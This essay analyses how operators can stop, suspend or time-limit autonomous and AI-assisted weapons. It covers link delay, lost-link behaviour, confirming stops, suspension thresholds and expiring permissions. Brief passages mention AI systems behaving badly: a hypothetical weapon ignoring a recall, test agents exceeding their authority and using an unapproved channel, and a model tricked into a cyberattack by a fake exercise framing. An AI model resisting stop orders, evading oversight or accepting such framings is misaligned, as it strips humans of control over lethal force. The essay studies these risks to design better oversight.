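In Ukraine, the Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly assess.

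A weekly total of 12,000 objects averages one every 50 seconds. If one person had to check them all, the review would be a formality, but five people working 40-hour weeks could spend a minute on each object, and 25 people could spend five minutes. Whether the review is more than a formality therefore depends on how many analysts Ukraine assigns to it, how many of the objects anyone proposes to attack and what the analysts can look up. The article gives no figures for these, so its warning is plausible but unproven.

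Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that if reviewers repeat the machine's work, the army loses much of the benefit of using it, but if they don't, they achieve little. Reviewers can partly avoid this dilemma by checking only what the machine does badly, such as detecting whether a building has changed its use. The article also acknowledges that reviewers catch real errors in some kinds of work.

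In September 2026 the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission heard testimony on military AI. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before harm occurred, and said that AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such faster decisions make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

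Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies ethics, argued that the type of software matters as well as its degree of autonomy. He said that a small change in the input to statistical AI can produce a very different output, and that investigators may be unable to work out why. A supervisor who has learned how older software fails may therefore not recognise this new kind of failure. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can also help people verify intelligence and detect changes in images.

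These are the views of informed witnesses, several of them from advocacy or research organisations, and not measurements of operators at work. Some asked for the missing evidence. Mysyshyn wanted tests, under realistic time pressure, of whether operators can interrupt a system, and Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI had identified targets correctly.

### Why a longer review does not repair late detection

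A seventy-two-hour authorisation procedure starts only after somebody has noticed the fault and reported it. If a fault begins at 08:00 on Friday and nobody recognises it until 08:00 on Sunday, permission arrives at 08:00 on Wednesday, five days after the fault began. Even a careful review cannot recover the two days lost before it started.

The procedure may even delay the report. An operator who knows that six offices will question her has a reason to collect more evidence before she files anything, so part of the procedure's delay may fall within *decide*. A technical office might discover that nine other vehicles have the same fault, which would shorten *notice* for them, but it could investigate with the first vehicle stopped.

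More time improves a decision only if it brings information that could change the decision. Suppose the commander thinks there is an 80% chance that the lorries are civilian. If six offices study the same video and learn nothing new, the chance is still 80% after three days. A five-minute call to a checkpoint that inspected the lorries could help much more. If the checkpoint correctly identifies civilian and military lorries 95% of the time, a report of "civilian" raises the chance to about 99%, and a report of "military" lowers it to about 17%.

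A strike on a school in Minab, southern Iran, shows why the source of information matters. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the building and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. US military investigators have said that American forces probably carried out the strike. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and it is not publicly known whether AI helped select the target. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it. By 2026 the school had a website. If outdated records caused the strike, as they did at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a longer review of those records would probably not have helped, but a brief search for the building's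 current use might have.

The commission opened its hearing with an example of a much faster decision. In 2004 Nick Ellison, a US Army squad leader in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A supervisor watching the car through a drone's camera might not have been able to see the man's face, however long she had to decide.

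## Getting a stop order to the weapon

Ellison's soldiers were near enough to hear his order to hold fire. An operator supervising a weapon from another country needs consoles, radios, satellites and software to carry her order. The time these take makes up the last two terms of the latency sum, *transmit* and *comply*.

### From the console to the weapon

A stop order usually goes through five steps:

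1. **Authenticate.** The console adds a code to show that the order is genuine.
2. **Send.** A radio or satellite link carries the order.
3. **Receive.** The weapon's computer checks the code and accepts or rejects the order.
4. **Execute.** The weapon ceases fire, turns away or switches off.
5. **Confirm.** The weapon reports what it has done.

The code works like a signature. The console calculates it from the wording of the order and a secret key, and the weapon checks it with a matching key. An enemy without the key can't produce a valid code. If each order also has its own serial number, an enemy who records a genuine stop order can't reuse it the next day.

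Computers normally do all this in a small fraction of a second, whereas the imagined security office took twelve hours to decide whether the commander's request was genuine. But the office's check covers more, because a valid code shows only that the order came from a console with the right key, not who was sitting there or whether that person had good reason to stop the weapon. If somebody loads the wrong key before take-off, strict checking will make the weapon reject every genuine stop order.

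### Delay on the link

Many long-range drones communicate through geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres. Radio waves travel at 299,792 kilometres per second. If the operator and the weapon are both directly below the satellite, the order goes up and down once, which takes

**2 × 35,786 / 299,792 = 0.24 seconds**

The order and a reply together take 0.48 seconds. If both ends are at the edge of the satellite's view, each leg is about 41,700 kilometres long and the order alone takes 0.28 seconds. Better electronics cannot shorten these times, but using lower satellites can. For satellites 500 to 1,500 kilometres up, *UAV Command and Control, Navigation and Surveillance* (2018) gives a round trip of 10 to 30 milliseconds.

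Real links are slower because equipment has to process the signal, which often also crosses networks on the ground. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (Baltaci, Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of three links at an Airbus test site near Munich, including a mesh, a network in which nearby drones relay data for one another. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Hobbs) gives typical delays for larger aircraft. *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates from RTCA, an American aviation standards body. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre) takes a range for long-distance military flights from a 2005 Dutch report. The table doubles the delay where a source gives only the one-way figure.

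| Link | Order and reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh of nearby drones | About 0.005 seconds | Measurement, Baltaci and colleagues |
| Private 5G network | About 0.03 seconds | Measurement, Baltaci and colleagues |
| Low-orbit satellite | 0.15 to 0.2 seconds | Measurement, Baltaci and colleagues |
| Nearby ground antenna | About 0.2 seconds | Typical value, Hobbs |
| Ground-based link | About 0.45 seconds | RTCA estimate, Hayashi and colleagues |
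| Geostationary satellite | About 1.4 seconds | RTCA estimate, Hayashi and colleagues |
| Military flight beyond line of sight | 0.5 to 2 seconds | Dutch report, Thirtyacre |

The delay on the low-orbit link was at least five times the 10 to 30 milliseconds that distance alone would explain. Baltaci and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the satellite backhaul, which carries the signal onward through the operator's network. The RTCA figures describe what the technology can achieve, and Hayashi and colleagues warn that real delays may be longer.

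Older press reports mention longer delays. SatNews (2009) reported that the US Air Force kept take-off and landing crews near the front line to avoid a two-second satellite delay. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, a squadron commander cites a six-second delay as the reason crews in the United States did not fly entire Predator missions. Neither report explains how the delay was measured.

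Even six seconds is only 1/43,200 of seventy-two hours. Delays of this size harm steering much more than stopping, because a pilot has to make many corrections, all of them late, while a stop order only has to arrive once. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights, scored from −1 for the worst position to 1 for the best. In fast engagements, a delay of 1.25 seconds between a pilot's input and the visible response lowered the average score by 0.406, a loss he thinks would probably decide a fight between equals.

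Hobbs explains that an aircraft needing constant steering would be difficult to fly over a satellite link and could not survive a break in it. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore have some automation on board, and their pilots have become supervisors. So the delay on the link is one reason there is an autonomous system to override.

A working link can also deliver data late. Baltaci and colleagues sent a steady stream of 10 megabits per second from a drone over mesh, 5G and satellite links at once. The mesh could carry the whole stream by itself, but the 5G and satellite links could each carry only about half of it. As the drone moved out of range of one link or another, the connection survived, but data piled up and arrived in bursts.

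If only one of the slower links remained, the backlog would grow by 5 megabits every second. After ten seconds it would reach 50 megabits, and a new picture would wait ten seconds to be sent. The operator's console would still show a working connection, but she would be watching events ten seconds old. In the experiment, data flowed from the drone to the ground, so the main risk it reveals is that the operator notices a fault late. But a stop order could be delayed in the same way if it shared a queue with other data, so it needs priority over everything else on the link.

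### Jamming and lost link

An enemy can jam a link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver cannot pick out the order. A small jammer near the weapon may be enough, because the operator's signal is faint by the time it arrives. Links also fail without enemy interference. Hobbs mentions hills that block the signal, wrongly selected frequencies, loose plugs and a screen lock that shuts the pilot out of her console.

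He divides a lost-link event into three stages. In the first, the aircraft continues with its last command while a timer runs, because reacting to every interruption of a few milliseconds would be disruptive. When the timer expires, the aircraft begins a pre-programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal. The last stage begins when the link returns and the pilot takes control again.

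The first stage is the most dangerous for an armed system because the last command it received may include permission to fire, so the timer setting matters a great deal. One pilot told researchers that his aircraft kept losing its link and turning for home, which wasted fuel, so he set the timer to just short of the mission's length. If the aircraft had lost its link early on, it would have flown without contact for almost the whole flight. On an autonomous weapon, the same setting could leave people without an override for hours.

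After the timer expires, the weapon's behaviour depends on what its designers or crew have chosen:

| Behaviour | What the weapon does | Effect on the override |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back towards its base | A stop order may get through once the weapon leaves the jammed area |
| Loiter | Circles at a chosen point | The order must wait for the link, and fuel limits the wait |
| Continue | Carries on with its mission | No override is possible unless the link returns |
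| Self-destruct | Blows itself up or crashes at a chosen place | Nothing is left to stop, but the explosion or wreckage may hurt people |

These behaviours mostly concern movement. A drone could still attack something on its way home, so its designers must also decide whether it keeps permission to fire. The US rule on lost communications partly covers this.

Suppose a weapon expects a check signal every second and holds its fire if none arrives for 30 seconds. This limits the *transmit* term to about 30 seconds, because either the stop order arrives or the missing check signals stop the weapon. Without this rule, the term has no upper limit when a link fails. The operator could also stop the weapon by switching off her own transmitter. But an enemy could disarm it by jamming it for 30 seconds. An army could probably accept that for a patrol among civilians, but it would be a serious weakness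 in a system that protects soldiers from incoming drones.

Lost-link procedures can go wrong. Pilots may have to update them as often as every ten minutes, because a route that is safe at the start of a flight may be dangerous later. Hobbs reports a case in which nobody had updated the procedure, and the aircraft would have flown into high ground if it had lost its link. The next crew found the error when they took over. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM* describes a Predator drone that lost its video and command links about a minute after a change of crew. It should have flown a pre-programmed emergency route, but searchers never found the aircraft or the crash site.

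On 13 September 2009, an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan stopped responding to its controllers and flew towards the border with Tajikistan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), the controllers tried repeatedly to regain control before an F-15E fighter fired a missile at the drone as a last resort. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states that the drone hit a mountainside and that no civilian injuries were reported. Firing on the drone was a kind of override, but it depended on a fighter being within reach and the target being large and slow.

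Another last resort, for armed ground robots, is for somebody to walk up to the robot and stop it. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 under remote control, with a reload every 48 hours. If a robot lost contact just after a reload, it might be two days before anyone was due to reach it.

### When the link comes back

An accident at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023 shows that reconnection can be dangerous too. A Reaper landed normally and its pilot moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the aircraft lost the signal from its control station. Its lost-link software applied full power and the aircraft took off again, as its designers had intended, to get safely away from the ground.

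Six seconds after take-off, the link came back and control returned to the pilot. The pilot's throttle was still set to idle, so the engine went to idle. The aircraft stalled four seconds later and hit the runway 15 seconds after the link returned. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost a drone worth $21.5 million. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the loss of the link and the crew's failure to follow the procedure for an aborted landing. The crew should have set the throttle to match the aircraft's automatic settings or switched off the ground transmitter.

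If an operator had authorised an attack before the link failed, and the console still held that setting, a badly designed weapon could regain permission to attack when the link returned, without anyone making a new decision. A safer weapon would continue to hold its fire until a person gave a new order.

### Munitions in flight

An order that stops a drone or launcher does not stop a bomb or missile it has already released. No one can call off the munition unless it can still receive orders.

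The Switchblade 300 is a small American munition that flies around while its operator looks for a target. It sends back video, and the operator can break off an attack and choose another target. The standard JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into one guided by satellite navigation, has no link for receiving orders after release. A bomb dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance, and the crew cannot stop it if civilians approach the target during that time.

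With a munition like the Switchblade, a stop becomes useless only shortly before impact. In an invented example, a munition dives at 40 metres per second and must miss its target by at least 20 metres. If it can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, the turn takes

**√(2 × 20 / 10) = 2 seconds**

The operator needs another second to react. The link delay counts twice, because the picture reaches her late and her order then takes time to arrive. Over a local radio link, each delay is 0.1 seconds, so if something happens in the last 3.2 seconds, or 128 metres, she cannot stop the weapon in time to save anyone. With RTCA's estimate of 0.72 seconds each way for a geostationary satellite, the limit is 4.4 seconds, or about 178 metres.

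She also needs somewhere safe to send the munition. It still carries explosives and its battery will soon run out, so turning it away from one group of people does not help if it comes down among others.

### Self-guidance in Ukraine

Many small attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot who watches live video and steers by radio. The link tends to fail during the attack, because the drone drops behind trees and buildings and the target may have a jammer. Designers have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software tracks it in the video and steers the drone into it without further orders.

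An opinion article in The Cipher Brief that covers events into 2026 reports that most Ukrainian systems still have a human in or on the loop. These systems use autonomy for terminal guidance, flying through jamming and avoiding collisions, and fully autonomous weapons remain rare.

A drone with terminal guidance is designed to continue its attack if the radio link fails, because it would be of little use against a jammed target if it broke off whenever it lost contact. If the link still works, the pilot may be able to turn the drone away, depending on how its makers designed the controls. At 100 kilometres per hour, the drone covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, about as long as the bomb takes to fall. During that time, nobody may be able to act on anything that has changed since a person chose the target.

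A drone without terminal guidance is not always safer for civilians. If it loses contact with its pilot near the ground, it may crash at random, whereas one with terminal guidance at least heads for the object the pilot chose. The most serious concern is that the software may lose the target behind smoke or a wall and then follow a similar object. Designers could reduce that risk by limiting how far the drone may fly without contact and by making it break off the attack if it loses sight of the target.

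Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone attacks incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. As with Iron Dome, nobody is aboard the targets, so losing the chance to call off an interception is less serious than losing the chance to call off a strike on a lorry.

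Ukraine may also come to depend more on long links. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take drone operators off the battlefield, where they have suffered heavy losses, and the near-term goal is to let them work from anywhere in the country. Their orders would then have to cross more networks before reaching the last radio link, and any of those networks could fail.

### Confirming that the weapon has stopped

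An operator who has sent a stop order needs to know whether it worked. "Stop received" on her screen is weaker evidence than it seems:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The console shows the order as sent | The transmitter worked | The weapon may not have received the order |
| The weapon acknowledges the order | The order arrived | The weapon may not have carried it out |
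| The weapon reports that it has stopped | Its software has registered the halt | Other drones or programs may be continuing |
| A separate sensor or observer sees no further action | The visible activity has ended | Something may be continuing out of view |

Operators also cannot tell from a missing reply whether their commands are reaching the aircraft. On 8 March 2016, a software fault locked a Predator crew's controls, and the crew had to switch to a second set. About five seconds after they regained contact, the link carrying data from the aircraft failed, but the link carrying their commands to it kept working. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017), the crew believed that both links had failed and that the aircraft was flying its emergency route. But it was still responding to the second set of controls, where the throttle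 was at idle, and it descended until it hit the ground.

The crew had no clear sign that their commands were still getting through. A weapons operator could make the opposite mistake and assume that a stop order had arrived when it hadn't. If she gets no reply, she should treat the weapon as still active and send the order again, by another route if possible. Repeating a stop order does no harm because a weapon that has already stopped stays stopped, whereas repeating an order such as "turn left ten degrees" could send an aircraft the wrong way.

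Voice radio is one possible backup, but it may fail at the same time as the control link. Hobbs explains that a remote pilot's radio conversations with air traffic control usually pass through the aircraft, so losing the link to the aircraft cuts them off too. One crew that lost both needed several minutes to find the controllers' telephone number.

### Stopping everything the system has set in motion

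Confirming a stop order is harder when one system assigns tasks to others. A lead drone may direct a group of smaller ones, and a planning program may pass tasks to separate software agents. Even after the lead drone acknowledges a stop order, the smaller drones may still be carrying out their earlier instructions.

Suppose a commander sends a stop order to 20 drones and each has a 99% chance of receiving it, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 receive it is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so in nearly one case in five at least one drone carries on. If the commander sends the order twice, and each drone's chance of receiving the second is independent of whether it received the first, the chance that every drone receives at least one rises to 99.8%. Jamming makes the independence of the two attempts doubtful, because a drone that missed the first order may miss the second for the same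 reason.

If 18 drones stop after 2 seconds, one after 10 seconds and the last, which is behind a hill, after 6 minutes, the average is about 20 seconds. That average is well within a harm window of one minute, even though the last drone keeps its permission to attack for five minutes too long.

A more speculative worry is that an AI system might receive a stop order and not comply. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that ignores a recall because it conflicts with an order to "defend at all costs". In AISI's tests, by contrast, agents exceeded their authority, but their activity ended when staff terminated the runs.

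The 2026 Eurasia Review opinion article that imagined the logistics program that kept redirecting shipments also proposes that military programme offices measure how long it takes to withdraw authority from every delegated process and queued job and bring the whole system to a safe state. The system would pass the test only if this took no longer than the mission allowed. Evaluators would withdraw permission halfway through a task, disable outside services and feed the system unreliable data, and they would report the conditions under which they obtained each result. A system with a good average time would still fail if an occasional delay missed a critical deadline. Adding a new tool or changing how the system delegates work would require a new assessment.

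Under the proposal, an AI system's own report that it had stopped would not count as proof. Operators would need records from the systems that grant permissions and carry out actions, and the AI must not be able to alter those records. If the records were missing, operators would treat control as unverified and reduce the AI's permissions, even without evidence of harm.

This is a better test than pressing a stop button and timing the first reply, but it covers only the processes that evaluators know about. The agents in OpenAI's tests communicated through a channel that nobody had approved, so a list of authorised connections would have missed it. Finding everything related to a fault can also take far longer than the first stop. At OpenAI, the last shutdown came ten days after the first stops.

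## Procedures that suspend first and review afterwards

Even if a stop order reaches every drone in seconds, it comes three days late when six offices must approve it first. An army could instead suspend the system immediately and have the same six offices review the decision afterwards. The review could still take seventy-two hours, but the system would not be firing during that time.

### One person to stop, several to resume

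In the reworked case, the commander sees at 08:00 on Monday that her system is targeting civilian lorries, and she calls the watch officer on duty at headquarters. Any authorised watch officer may suspend the system without asking anyone else. The system has stopped firing by 08:01. The six offices then ask their usual questions, and on Thursday morning the general decides only whether the system may resume.

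At a rate of one wrong attack every six hours, the original procedure allowed twelve during its seventy-two-hour wait. With a one-minute wait, the chance of even one is about 1 in 360. If the army also gave the commander the authority to stop the system, she wouldn't need to make the call.

If any one of six officers can stop the system, and each is independently reachable 95% of the time, the chance that none can be reached is under one in ten million. But if a network fault cuts off all six 1% of the time, that chance rises to about 1%. A seventh officer on the same network would hardly help. A second network that also fails 1% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the risk to about one in 10,000.

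Giving more people the authority to stop the system also produces more mistaken stops. If each officer makes one every 300 days of operation, six officers will make one every 50 days. The army can tolerate these mistakes more easily if it can reverse them quickly. An officer who knows that the system will be out of use for three days may hesitate to suspend it, which brings back some of the delay the new procedure was meant to remove.

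One solution is a faster procedure for reversing suspensions that were obvious errors. If the watch officer finds within ten minutes that she has misread a map, and a second officer agrees, they could restore the system together. Less clear cases would go to the full review. The faster procedure needs strict limits, because a hurried restart can reverse a justified suspension, as OpenAI's did in July.

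The officers also need to know that they have the authority to suspend a system. The Lieber Institute article argues that states need a structure of authority and accountability for people who re-enter the loop. A written list of who may suspend which system would provide part of that structure.

### How likely a fault must be

A watch officer will often have to act on a doubtful report. Let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *H* the harm that a faulty system would do during the review if it kept running, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. If she leaves the system running, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If she suspends it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Suspending is better when *p* × *H* is the larger of the two, which means that

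**p > C / (C + H)**

For the lorries, *H* is 12, the number of wrong attacks in seventy-two hours. Suppose a needless pause does as much harm as three wrong attacks, because it leaves a road unguarded. The threshold is then 3/15, or 20%. The commander's estimate is 80%, so the officer should suspend the system. A checkpoint report that the lorries were military would lower the estimate to about 17%, which is slightly below the threshold and would justify resuming.

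The formula includes no loss from a pause when the fault is real. But a system that attacks some civilian lorries may also be keeping enemy lorries off the road, and suspending it would remove that protection. If the loss from a pause is the same whether or not the fault is real, the threshold becomes *C*/*H*, or 25%.

A faster review does not necessarily change the threshold. If both kinds of harm build up steadily, a twelve-hour review reduces *H* to 2 and *C* to 0.5, and the threshold stays at 20%. The shorter review is still better, because it reduces the loss from either kind of wrong decision.

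American courts face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court can decide the case. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the appeals judge Richard Posner (1986) considered an injunction that a distributor had won against a supplier that had ended their contract. His test, which can be written as the same inequality, compares the harm from wrongly refusing an injunction with the harm from wrongly granting one, each multiplied by the probability of that error.

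Critics disliked Posner's attempt to turn a judge's decision into a formula, and an officer with ten seconds is less able than a judge to estimate its three quantities. The formula is more useful to planners, who can work out a threshold before the mission and turn it into a simple order, such as "suspend if an observer reports a civilian vehicle marked as a target".

### When a pause is too dangerous

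The answer reverses when *C* is large. Suppose a ship's missile defence may have a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard. If missiles are approaching and a needless pause would kill 200 sailors, the threshold is 200/202, or about 99%. The officer should leave the defence running unless she is almost certain of the fault.

On a quiet day, the same ship might face only one chance in 1,000 that an attack will begin during the pause. The expected loss from a needless pause then falls to 0.2 lives and the threshold for suspending the defence falls to about 9%, so the officer should suspend it on fairly weak evidence.

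*Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) exempts missile defences from its five-second minimum. A blanket exemption like this would be too broad here, because it would protect the ship during an attack but also keep a doubtful weapon running in port, where a pause would do a thousandth as much harm in this example.

### Permission that expires

A suspension works only if somebody notices the fault and gets an order through. Expiring permission removes both conditions, because the system may use force only for a fixed period and stops at the end of it unless a person renews the permission. Renewal requires somebody to decide that the mission should continue, unlike the regular check signal that a weapon can use to detect a lost link, which shows only that the radio works.

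Suppose the commander's system has permission for four hours at a time and loses contact with headquarters at a random moment. It can keep firing for up to four hours, or two on average. If it makes one wrong attack every six hours, it will make an average of one-third of a wrong attack before it stops, compared with twelve over three days.

The drawback is that a healthy system also stops if a renewal fails. Three days of four-hour permissions require 18 renewals. If one officer handles them all and has an independent 95% chance of being reachable each time, the chance that all 18 succeed is only about 40%. If either of two officers can renew, and their absences are independent, the chance rises to about 96%. Allowing them to renew half an hour early would raise it further.

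Officers can start renewing permission out of habit, particularly at four in the morning. An officer who presses a button every four hours without looking also lets the system keep running with any fault it has. The renewal screen could show her the last few targets and have her confirm what they were. Software should never renew the permission automatically, because the system would then in effect have permanent permission.

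US nuclear bombers followed a related rule during the Cold War, which the Air Force called "Fail Safe". Before take-off, crews were told to turn back at a set point on their route unless they received a "go" word. The Air Force's chief of staff described the rule in a top-secret 1958 paper, which the Office of the Historian has since published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*.

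The rule was partly meant to help the force respond faster. The chief of staff worried that weak early warning and slow decisions would leave the bombers on the ground during a Soviet attack. Commanders could launch bombers on uncertain evidence because the crews would return by default, whereas they could not recall a missile launched on a false alarm. On 1 March 1958 the chief of staff therefore ordered the head of Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

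In tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft. If 100 bombers took off in a real war, five might therefore turn back when they should continue. If crews were instead told to attack unless recalled, the same rate of radio failure during a false alarm would send five nuclear-armed bombers to their targets.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reports that crews who received the order still had to check it with their base and go through several cross-checks. The precedent is limited, however, because the rule depended on the crew's obedience. Burr (2010), in notes on Air Force films for the National Security Archive, points out that bomber crews could have used their weapons without orders, and quotes a former pilot who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic lock to prevent it. The rule also did not make the flights safe. Nuclear-armed B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain and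 Greenland after the chief of staff had claimed that launching the bombers carried not "the slightest risk" if an alert proved false.

An uncrewed weapon has no crew to obey such a rule, so the timer has to work as a lock. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher who studies control of autonomous systems, made a similar proposal in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The system would pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation did not arrive in that time. He would put the check outside the AI, at the point where the action takes effect, and ideally in hardware that the AI does not control.

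His reason is that an enemy may be able to persuade an AI to ignore its restrictions. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers convinced a model that it was in an authorised defensive exercise and used it against about thirty organisations. A separate timer has no instructions to reinterpret. It can still fail if a maintenance crew sets it wrongly, as the drone pilot did when he set his lost-link timer to nearly the length of the mission.

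Oktenli would also vary the need for approval with the stakes. A system could gather more sensor data by itself, but would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings. He warns that checking each action separately can miss a series of steps that each look harmless but together cause harm. An officer who renews a permission should therefore see what the system has done over the whole period and what it proposes to do next.

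Some weapons cannot wait for approval or receive a stop order. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argues in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that requiring live supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon in all cases is "neither realistic nor desirable". One American air-dropped weapon releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks an armoured vehicle within seconds. Supervising them individually would take 40 operators. Work fears that such a rule would lead commanders to use unguided weapons that do more harm to civilians.

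This example, like Horowitz's missile in flight, is a poor guide to a patrol that lasts for days. Work himself would require commanders to take "appropriate action" when they obtain evidence that an autonomous weapon may be malfunctioning. He also explains that the US military has limited where autonomous weapons can search and for how long, and the time limit amounts to an expiry date.

Even those limits did not always satisfy the Pentagon. It developed and tested the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link could have let people intervene, but it would have raised the cost and added a weakness for an enemy to exploit.

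By contrast, the Navy fielded CAPTOR, an anchored mine that waited for enemy submarines and launched a torpedo at them. Work considers its risk of unintended attacks extremely low, because it lay in deep water and ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where it was. A long period of permission may be acceptable there, but a road used by civilians needs a much shorter one.

### Restoring permission slowly

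Some suspensions happen automatically, when a weapon's own checks detect a problem. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli considers a munition that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a single good position update arrives. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading returns to normal, the munition may attack because of a brief improvement.

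Oktenli's answer is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it only on lasting evidence. Engineers use a similar principle, called hysteresis, in thermostats. A heater that switched on below 20 degrees and off above 20 would keep switching back and forth, so the thermostat turns it on at 19 and off at 21. Oktenli calls the equivalent problem in weapons "permission flapping". He proposes a recovery rule with four parts:

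1. **State the conditions for each action.** A system may need less evidence to navigate than to attack. Lawyers and commanders should see those conditions before anyone fields the weapon.
2. **Make recovery slower than withdrawal.** One clean image should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted data. The system may need persistent evidence, an independent source, a new human decision or some combination.
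3. **Tie permission to the evidence that justified it.** If the software version, the target track or the navigation data change before the weapon fires, the earlier permission lapses.
4. **Attack the recovery process in tests.** Testers should try to make the system regain permission too early, and record its permissions throughout the attempt.

He does not propose a single recovery time, because a short-range defence facing a mass attack has different needs from a munition near civilians. For the commander's patrol, lasting evidence might be that technicians had found the fault and the corrected software had correctly classified recordings of the same lorries. The army could then restore permission in stages, with a person approving each shot for the first day.

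The evidence for Oktenli's methods is still thin. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap* describes software with four levels of authority. As trust in a vehicle's sensors falls, the vehicle slows to half speed, then to quarter speed while it returns home, and finally switches off its motors. It regains authority only after trust has stayed high for a set time. Oktenli reports that 3.4% of actions were unsafe over 350 simulated runs, compared with 42.3% under a simple threshold and 18.7% under an established switching method.

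These are an inventor's own simulation results, reported in a proposal written to interest the Pentagon's research agency. He proposed 75 physical runs with a small rover whose parts cost $484. Those tests would count an action as unsafe if it broke a limit on speed or turning, so they would not measure errors in choosing targets.

Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) deals more directly with recovery after a lockout. It combines five kinds of evidence, including the trend in sensor trust, confirmation by operators and the time since the lockout, into a score that determines how far the system may resume operation. Recovery has four phases, so it can be partial. The software is a research version not intended for deployment, and its documentation lists gaps such as the lack of a formal proof that nothing can bypass it.

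### Deciding before the mission

A slow review does the least harm when it takes place before the system has permission to fire. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for periods when people cannot intervene. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients record which treatments they would accept if they later lost the capacity to decide.

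A directive would follow a long period of planning. Commanders, lawyers, engineers and other specialists would work through possible situations in simulation. They would slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, to give people time to consider each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a submarine patrol, to keep people's attention. The commander would then sign the directive, which would set out the authorised missions, the conditions in which the system may operate, legal duties, safety procedures and who is responsible for what. The system would keep records for later review.

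Devitt argues that if a state considers an autonomous weapon justified, it should have to explain why in a directive. She does not argue that any particular weapon is justified. She also holds that the commander's consent must be informed, because a commander who signs after seeing only part of the evidence cannot properly be responsible for the result.

Much of the six offices' work could move to this stage:

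| Question | Before the mission | After a suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report accurate? | Agree what counts as a credible report | Check it against observers and recordings |
| Who covers the gap? | Assign a reserve patrol | Send the patrol |
| Is it a fault or a bad setting? | Record the tested software and settings | Compare the system with that record |
| Were the lorries lawful targets? | Define which vehicles the system may attack | Find out what these lorries were |
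| Is the request genuine? | Issue codes and list the authorised officers | Confirm the order with the officer |
| Does the general agree? | Approve the conditions for suspending | Decide whether to resume |

This preparation makes the pause safer as well as faster. If a reserve patrol is ready, *C* is smaller, so the officer can suspend on weaker evidence.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter to patients. Illness changes quickly, and people find it very hard to discuss in advance every situation that may arise. War is no more predictable than illness. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that a machine, unlike a patient, will not change its mind about the agreement.

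That reply addresses only the machine's behaviour. A system can follow its directive exactly while civilians begin using a road that was empty when the commander signed. An advance directive is therefore a poor substitute for a stop order where a stop is possible. The directive would be more useful if it also named who may suspend the system and set an expiry date for the whole permission.

### Jamming, forged orders and predictable retreats

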